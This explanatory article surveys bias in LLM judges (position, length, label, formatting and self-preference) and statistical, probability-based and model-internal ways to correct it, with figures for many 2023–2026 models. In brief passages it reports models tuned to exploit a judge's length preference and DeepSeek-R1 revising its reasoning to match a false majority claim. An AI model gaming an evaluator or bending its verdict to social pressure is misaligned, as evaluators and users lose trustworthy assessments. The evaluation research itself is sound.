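# Correcting bias in LLM judges with methods that have no human counterpart

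## What is an LLM judge, and which corrections could not be applied to a human one?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that grades what other models write. Developers use judges because open-ended tasks have no answer key. A short script can check whether an arithmetic answer equals 42, but not whether a travel blog post is engaging. People can judge that, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using LLMs instead. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also described several ways in which factors unrelated to quality led to wrong verdicts, and a large literature on correcting them has followed.

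Some proposed corrections resemble advice a chief examiner might give a colleague, such as a reminder that a long answer is not always a good one. Others adjust the judge's verdicts arithmetically without changing its reasoning, and still others alter the model itself.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, usually some grading criteria, the user's question and one or more candidate answers. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers and chooses the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test, while single scores can miss subtle differences and tend to drift when the judge model changes.

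A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The visible verdict, such as "A" or "4", is either a random draw from those probabilities or the most likely token. Many judges write a short explanation first. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, compared the scores of "A" and "B" directly on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but had to extract a letter from the returned text for commercial ones. The letter alone doesn't show how uncertain the judge was. In their stochastic test, the judge gave the first answer between a 20% and an 80% chance on 43% of pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", a newer kind of judge that returns only a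 probability for each allowed answer. Most of the eight were fine-tuned language models.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) counts the model, the prompt template, the grading criteria and the software that reads off the verdict as parts of a judge, and treats a change in any of them as a new judge. In its tests on 102 tasks, one model picked the answer that the benchmark marks as better 82% of the time under neutral criteria and 59% under strict ones, with ties counted as misses.

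LLM judges' verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards and to train new ones. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, reports a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's. In October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking site Arena began using an LLM judge to decide which of an AI agent's command-line calls had failed, and many models changed rank. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of judges in training, where they supply the preference labels or rewards for the next model. Bias that would only misplace a model on a leaderboard can, in training, pass to the new model.

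### The leanings that matter here

Position bias is a preference for the answer shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's answer more detailed than one from Vicuna, an open model, when GPT-3.5's answer came first. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer.

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer or more elaborate answers beyond what their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything, and put the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the lengthened answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. The name "length bias" is slightly imprecise, because Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini rewarded authoritative-sounding elaboration but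 penalised obvious filler.

Label bias is a preference for a particular answer token, such as "A". It is easily confused with position bias because the first answer is usually labelled "Assistant A". Zheng and colleagues separated the two by renaming the assistants. This reduced the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%, so much of its apparent position bias was label bias.

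Scoring bias is the pointwise version, a leaning towards a particular grade. Several studies reviewed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) noted that LLM judges' scores cluster around the middle of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any shift in scores that follows a change to the scoring prompt. That work began when the developers of a financial-advice assistant added one sample answer worth 4 points to the judge's prompt and the scores of unrelated answers moved.

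Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They drew no conclusion about whether this was self-preference, partly because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

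### Bias against what standard?

All of these definitions depend on "quality", which someone has to define. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time has a length bias only if the longer answer should win less often than that.

The easiest standard to apply is that identical answers should tie. Any preference between them is an error, so nobody needs to label anything. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor gives in darkness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) extends the idea to a whole test set in which the right verdict is always a tie, and measures bias as the probability that the judge picks the suspect answer minus the probability that it picks the other. Passing the test with identical answers does not prove much, though, because the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested returned a tie for every identical pair and still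 preferred the answers with doubled lists.

Experimenters can also control the quality of the texts they give the judge. Xu and colleagues assembled short texts about the Moon from stocks of true and false statements, defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and added empty elaboration to some texts independently of quality. Lukassen and colleagues started from pairs with a known better answer, altered something irrelevant and checked whether the verdict changed. Because a judge's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't, they also sent each original prompt twice and counted only the changes in excess of those that repetition alone produced. In one test, they instead broke the reasoning in the better answer, so keeping the original verdict was the sign of bias.

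The remaining standard is human preference, which is harder to rely on when people share the judge's bias. AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers from the start but did not correct for length, because the human raters in their data also favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that human preference would probably not have allowed. Usami and colleagues point out that some pairs have more than one defensible rating, so a judge that disagrees with a label is not necessarily wrong.

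### A formula for a verdict

One formula describes most of the corrections. In the version of Xu and colleagues, the probability that the judge prefers the answer it sees first is

P(first answer preferred) = σ( θ₁ − θ₂ + c · (x₁ − x₂) + κ )

θ₁ and θ₂ are the quality of the first and second answers. The x's are the values of a covariate, a measurable feature such as length, and c is how strongly that feature sways the judge. The last term, κ (kappa), is the position bias, which is positive if the judge leans towards the first answer and negative if it leans towards the second. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), and biases add on that scale. When c and κ are zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a standard way to turn a record of wins and losses into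 strengths.

As an invented example, suppose a terse answer is better than an elaborate one by 0.5 logits, and the judge adds 1 logit for elaboration and 0.4 for first place. With the terse answer first, the sum is 0.5 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the terse answer wins 48% of the time. With the elaborate answer first, the sum is −0.5 + 1 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the elaborate answer wins 71% of the time. Averaging the logits over the two orders cancels κ, the position term, but the elaborate answer still wins 62% of the time because it gets the elaboration bonus in either position. Removing c, the elaboration term, as well leaves only the 0.5-logit difference in quality, and the terse answer then wins 62% of the time.

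The covariate can be, for example, a count of formatting marks or an indicator of whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. With the indicator, c measures self-preference. If the first answer always has the same label, label bias is included in κ and can't be measured separately.

### Sorting the corrections by access

What a correction can do depends on how much access it has to the judge. Post-hoc corrections need only the finished verdicts and leave the judge unchanged. For example, anyone with a table of results can fit the formula above and subtract the term for length. Zheng and colleagues' two remedies for position bias are also post-hoc. One runs the judge with the answers in both orders and counts a win only if it holds in both, and the other assigns the order at random so that the effect averages out.

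Other methods need the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict. If a judge gives "A" too much weight regardless of the question, one can estimate the excess in logits and subtract it before reading the verdict. Commercial services do not always return these probabilities.

Corrections made inside the model require access to its files. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers set by training. Li and colleagues' survey includes a judge trained on pairs of answers in both orders, with the content of each written critique swapped to match. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), part of this newer line of work, locates a direction in the activations along which bias concentrates and then manipulates that direction. Almost all earlier work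 had looked only at inputs and outputs.

Remedies borrowed from psychology don't need this access. They change the text the judge reads by adding a warning about a named bias, a request to reason before answering, or an invitation to reconsider. Lukassen and colleagues instructed every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, so the position and length biases they recorded are those that remained after a warning. Subtracting κ shifts every verdict by a known amount, whereas a warning works only if the model acts on it, and it may also change verdicts that needed no correction.

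### How far "no human counterpart" holds

No one can read the probability that a human examiner was about to write "B", or add a vector to the examiner's thoughts. Examiners can say how confident they are, but that is another judgement with its own biases. A person also can't repeat a judgement with no memory of the first one. An examiner who reads the same two essays in reverse order an hour later will probably recognise them, but a language model called afresh will not, so memory of the first order can't affect its second verdict. Usami and colleagues add that the comparison between the two orders requires the serving system to stay stable between calls.

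The phrase "no human counterpart" fits corrections to finished verdicts much less well. Examiners in medicine have long called severe markers "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, estimated the severity of 1,259 examiners in a British physicians' examination from 142,030 marks given to 10,145 candidates. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* reports that differences in severity accounted for 12% of the variability in results. It also cites a communication skills test where the figure was 44%, over four times the share due to the students' ability.

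The tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a mark much as the formula above treats a verdict:

log( P(grade k) / P(grade k−1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The log-odds that a rater gives one grade rather than the grade below it rise with the quality of the work (θ) and fall with the difficulty of the task (δ), the severity of the rater (α) and the height of that step on the scale (τₖ). Once α is known, one can calculate the score an average rater would have given. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG) has adjusted candidates' scores this way since 2021 (*4 point grading model faqs*), and its *Many-Facet Rasch Model Certifying Exam Scoring* calls the result a "fair measure average". Researchers have also applied this equation to LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a severity scale calibrated on human raters of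 hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the equation to human and LLM raters separately.

Severity in human examiners is unfair because different candidates meet different examiners. But when one LLM judge marks every model, its severity lowers all the scores alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. A bias towards longer answers does change the ranking, and the closer human parallel to correcting it comes from leaderboards built on people's votes.

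Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and three counts of formatting marks to the Bradley–Terry regression on those votes. They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so a 20-token difference matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They cited the length correction for AlpacaEval, which had recently been used on an LLM judge, as a precedent for correcting human votes. They also warned that length may go along with real substance, which makes it hard to correct either kind of judge. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*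 describes a similar adjustment of human ratings for length, formatting and loading time.

In May 2026, Arena reported that people comparing two answers in the middle of an ordinary chat favoured the one on the left. It added a term to the regression to account for this preference, as κ does for LLM judges. "No human counterpart" is therefore a loose description of regression on verdicts. Unlike a warning, this method bypasses the judge's reasoning, and it does so equally for people and LLMs.

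Retraining is harder to classify, because human examiners are trained too, and practice on pairs shown in both orders might help some of them. But developers can retrain a copy of an LLM judge, compare it with the original on the same thousand pairs, and discard the copy if it does worse, which nobody can do with a human examiner.

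## How large are these biases in the judges of 2025 and 2026?

How much a correction helps depends on how large the bias is, and developers have since replaced the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023. Measurements of newer judges often conflict, sometimes even for the same model. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers showed the judge and how they counted its verdicts.

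### Pairs that ought to tie

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025 on pairs of answers that deserve a tie, and the judges were allowed to declare one. Bias scores run from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias.

In the test for position bias, the two answers were identical, and no judge scored above 0.04, a surplus of two verdicts in 50 pairs. Formatting had a much larger effect. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair was judged in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

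Some of this preference may be justified, since headings and lists make a technical answer easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing their scores fell to +0.25 and 0.00. Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The two readers agreed on only about half the pairs, so 57% is a rough figure.

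Soumik tested length bias using answers of 64 words on average and expanded versions of 178 words that added no new facts. On a scale where positive scores favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. These are the revised figures. The paper still includes a claim from an earlier version that every judge preferred the shorter answer, which arose because the first analysis confused the longer answer with the one presented first.

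The revised figures have weaknesses too. Claude's preference for brevity amounts to six verdicts out of 50. Soumik did not run the length pairs in both orders, and the longer answer came first in 34 of them, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36. In a companion test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

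### Fifteen judges on one scale

Xu and colleagues fitted the verdict formula, with its length term c and position term κ (positive when the judge favours the first answer), to fifteen judges. Each judge compared texts from the same series of 30-text sets, in both orders and with no ties allowed. The last column below converts κ into the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good, equally elaborate texts.

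| Judge | Sets of texts | Length coefficient | Position coefficient | Picks first of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 81% |
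| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 76% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 85% |

The five judges at the top are cheap models that could still tell good texts from bad. Their length coefficients are around 1 or higher, while those of most frontier models are much closer to zero. DeepSeek-Coder, at the bottom, was too weak to be useful as a judge. The coefficients can only be compared with one another, because verdicts alone do not determine their absolute size. The frontier samples were also small. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged a single set, so their low coefficients are only weak evidence of low bias.

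Position bias does not shrink in the same way as models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 all leaned clearly towards the first text. Each still picked out the five best texts in every set without any correction, because Xu and colleagues used every pair in both orders, so each text benefited from first place as often as its rivals did. If a developer runs each pair only once, always with the new model's answer first, the bias favours the new model.

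The size of a length bias also depends on the material. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of equal quality, it always chose the more elaborate text, and it always chose the Markdown version. They then tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark of human-labelled pairs, some of which include a worse answer designed to look attractive. On one subset of these, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. On ordinary pairs the two figures were 55% and 56%, so there was no length bias to correct.

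### How studies of the same judge can disagree

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured position bias on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Three judges compared 1,000 pairs of summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. Negative position coefficients mean a preference for the second summary, and the coefficients were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

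These numbers are on a different scale from those in the table. The BayesJudge model adds the coefficient to one answer's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the log-odds move by twice the coefficient. The doubled coefficient is −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini, against −0.84 in Xu and colleagues' table, and −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against −0.08. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on two of the three judges, but they differ widely on Claude Haiku 4.5, at −4.70 against +0.05. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on one.

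Neither study isolates the cause. One used news summaries and the other short texts about the Moon, the prompts differed, and only one study allowed ties. The material and the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked with the same summaries and showed almost no preference. Haiku's preference seems to have come from this combination of judge, task and prompt, and a correction fitted on one of the two tasks would be badly wrong on the other.

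Differences in how close the answers are in quality explain many of the other conflicts. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks. They found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts. The verdict formula predicts the effect of the quality gap. A judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient of +1.42 picks the first of two equal answers 81% of the time, 31 points more than an unbiased judge would. If one answer is better by 4 logits, the judge nearly always picks it in either position, so averaged over both orders, it picks whichever answer comes first only about 53% of the time.

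That may be why the largest recent survey found so little position bias in the same model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human verdicts, the figure was 0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Xu and colleagues' sets, by contrast, each contained at least five texts of exactly equal quality, and the judge had to choose between them. Across all the judges, the MT-Bench figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.041. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether Haiku leaned towards the second answer here too.

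The order of the answers usually affects verdicts more when the items are harder. Norman and colleagues also counted how often a verdict changed when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult items with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3-70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Repeating a prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest position bias, was also among the most likely to give the same verdict when a prompt was repeated.

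Soumik's five judges showed almost no order bias on identical answers, which a judge can recognize as the same and call a tie, but order still affected their verdicts on real MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports the same pattern under tighter control. Its judges declared every pair of identical plain answers a tie, and order effects appeared only when one of the answers displayed citations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the win rate of the answer with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders.

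Even the direction of the bias can change between studies. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second answer for both Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. This is weaker evidence than the other two results because there were so few questions, but it is still a reason to estimate the position term separately for each task and prompt.

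Measures of length bias conflict as well. Norman and colleagues report a correlation of at most about 0.01 between verdict and length difference for all 21 judges. One of them, Llama 3.3-70B, scored +0.44 on Soumik's expanded answers. However, a raw correlation is a poor test of bias, because a judge that rightly prefers fuller answers will show one without being biased. A judge that rewards elaboration and punishes filler may also show no correlation because the two effects cancel. Norman and colleagues caution against concluding that length bias is solved, since they used a single prompt template.

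### The newest judges

The most recent results are from October 2026, when Lukassen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For these models, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt unchanged did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. The newer models may do better partly because they follow the prompt's warning about order more closely.

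Length bias has reversed on this test. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers padded with redundant phrases, but all five of the 2026 judges penalized the padding, and better answers lost some verdicts because of it. A length penalty designed to correct an older judge would make this error worse. Because the padding was deliberately empty, the test doesn't show how the 2026 judges treat the kind of persuasive elaboration that GPT-4o-mini favored.

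Cheap judges remain much more sensitive to order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order within 1,120 pairs led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Lukassen and colleagues found position bias in all eight of their typed decision models, which return only probabilities. Up to 24 in 100 verdicts changed. Two of these models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly reacted to order when used as an ordinary judge.

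Self-preference is harder to measure, and there are fewer recent figures for it. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of work by coding agents, with one agent in each pair running on each model. Both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, and changing the judge moved the scores by about 4% of the full range. That shift combines any self-preference with other differences in the judges' preferences. It is large enough to affect close calls but too small to reverse the overall result.

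### Does reasoning at length help?

The ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B wrote a short explanation before its verdict, and the typed decision models built on it did not. Lukassen and colleagues say that their design can't show whether the explanation made the ordinary version steadier, because the models also differed in other ways, such as the extra fine-tuning.

Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, with judges in ordinary mode. In ordinary mode, between 83% and 91% of verdicts stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as a new order or a claim about what most people prefer. In thinking mode, between 91% and 94% did. Those ranges exclude the length test, which was the hardest: only 74% of verdicts stayed the same in ordinary mode.

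*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much a judge's score for a pair shifted when the order changed. Dropping the written reasoning always reduced the average squared shift, even when it increased the average shift. Squaring gives large shifts more weight, so judges that skipped the reasoning had fewer extreme reversals.

Long reasoning can also lead a judge to the wrong answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false statements that most people favoured the wrong answer. Reasoning models were less affected than ordinary ones on questions of fact but not on questions of preference, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 fell sharply. Its written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then mentioned the conflict with the supposed majority view and revised the argument to fit that view.

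Many of the figures for current models come from judges that did little or no reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to make all the judges comparable. Lukassen and colleagues set reasoning to low effort for the two models that require it. Their figures may not apply to a judge that reasons for several minutes about each pair.

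## How can a preference for length be removed from finished win rates?

Yann Dubois and colleagues describe the best-known correction for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It needs only the judge's finished verdicts. They estimate how strongly length affects the verdicts on a given model, then recalculate the model's win rate as if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. The estimated effect can be negative, so the method could also correct a judge that penalises long answers, as the newest judges penalised padded ones.

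### From 805 verdicts to one corrected win rate

AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The model under test answers each instruction, and a judge compares its answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge and the baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer across the 805 instructions.

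Dubois and colleagues then fit a logistic regression to those probabilities:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first bracket is the difference in overall strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ (phi) measures how strongly length affects the verdict. In the last term, γ_x (gamma) is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψs (psi) set how much that difficulty affects each model. The formula is the verdict formula from the first section, with quality split into a part for the model and a part for the instruction. It has no position term because AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers.

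The function tanh is close to a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. A length difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two standard deviations become 0.96, and three become 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns, so an answer already far longer than the other would gain almost nothing from another paragraph.

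The last step sets the length term to zero for every instruction and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose that on one instruction the model term is −0.3, the instruction term is zero, φ is 0.8 and the normalised length difference is 1. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, the sum is 0.31, and the model has a 57.7% chance of beating the baseline. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance falls below half, to 42.6%.

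Instruction difficulty needs a separate fit because all the models share it. Dubois and colleagues first ran one joint regression over the whole leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and kept the 805 difficulty values. They then fitted each model's remaining coefficients using only the verdicts on that model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard leaves every earlier score unchanged. Refitting the difficulties with each addition would make them more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues did not think the gain justified constantly changing published scores.

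The formula also keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate, identity and symmetry. Identity means that the baseline wins 50% of the time against itself, which holds because all three terms are then zero and σ(0) is 50%. Symmetry means that if one model beats another 60% of the time, the other wins 40%, which holds because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term. An analyst could add a term for another feature, such as the number of lists, and keep both properties as long as that term also reverses sign. The fitted coefficients also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs that the judge never compared.

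The estimate of φ comes entirely from variation in length. A model gets a positive φ if, after adjusting for difficulty, it does better on the instructions where its answers are longest relative to the baseline's. If its answers were always longer by about the same amount, the length term would be nearly constant and hard to distinguish from the model's strength. The method also depends on giving each model a single strength. If every answer had its own quality term, verdicts alone could not separate length from quality.

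### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues justify the calculation with a causal argument. The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through what the answer contains, and indirectly, through how long it is. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. They want to estimate the "controlled direct effect", which is the change in the verdict from replacing one model with the other while holding length fixed, here at a difference of zero.

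The regression predicts what the win rate would be if the models' answers were equally long. This prediction is right only if nothing outside the formula affects both length and the verdict. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control on Chatbot Arena, gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. If a model includes one on some questions and not on others, φ includes part of the benefit, and the correction removes that part.

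A second problem is that, even if the estimate is right, the extra text may contain information the user wanted. The indirect path is then part of the answer's quality.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined length bias by giving GPT-4 Turbo different writing instructions and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate fell below 50% when it repeated the same answer three times or added unrelated detail, and rose when it was asked for comprehensive answers. They concluded that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information an answer contains.

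Hu and colleagues also collected human votes. The table below shows win rates in percent. The first three columns of figures compare the answers with AlpacaEval's usual baseline. For the last column, they generated five sets of baseline answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and human raters compared each answer with a baseline in the same length range. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical writing.

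| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Human votes | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human votes at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues treat the large gaps between the first and third columns as a failure of length control, which is a little unfair because the raters behind the first column saw answers of different lengths, while the corrected figure is a prediction for equal lengths. The last column is a better standard. Compared with it, the corrected win rate is close for the detailed answers, about 6 points too high for the concise ones and nearly 10 too low for the enhanced ones. The error on the enhanced answers is the serious one, because people preferred those answers even to baselines of similar length, yet the corrected win rate shows no improvement.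 The last column is also an imperfect standard, since Hu and colleagues changed the length of the baseline's answers and not of the model's.

The alternative, AdapAlpaca, uses the same matched baselines with an LLM judge, whose win rates came within about one point of the human ones. Matching lengths before judging avoids the regression, but it requires generating extra baselines, and an answer written to a word limit may differ in more than length.

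*Play Favorites* (2025) found a case where there was little to correct. The LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same answers, because people had also rated the longer answers highly. Removing the effect of length from the judges' scores would have removed part of what the human raters counted as quality. But if the raters themselves overvalued length, the regression would have hidden the same bias in the judges.

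The right length for an answer often depends on things the prompt leaves out. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. It proposes adding a word limit to the prompt. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest as usual. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo broke these limits on 46% to 49% of AlpacaEval's instructions. An explicit limit makes length part of the task, so there is less reason to correct win rates for it afterwards.

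### Results on the models of 2024

The first results are now mainly of historical interest because they rely on a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and on models that developers have since replaced. Dubois and colleagues asked each model to be concise, then to give as much detail as possible. Between these prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

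The correction helped less with other models. Claude 2.1's win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% across prompts before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between concise and verbose answers grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points, although it shrank relative to the model's score. Averaged over the models tested, the relative spread across prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

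The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The largest falls were among open models tuned on preference data, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward length.

The corrected win rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94. The comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's scores were not yet corrected for style, so they still reflected voters' own preference for longer answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the regression removed exactly the right amount of that preference.

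### Two simpler corrections and an attack

Users of AlpacaEval had already suggested simpler methods. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then averages the win rates of the two groups. It is unstable when one group is small, as it is for a model that nearly always writes more than the baseline. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. It is easy to compute, but the scores of two opponents may not add up to 100%, as true win rates do.

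| Win rate | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

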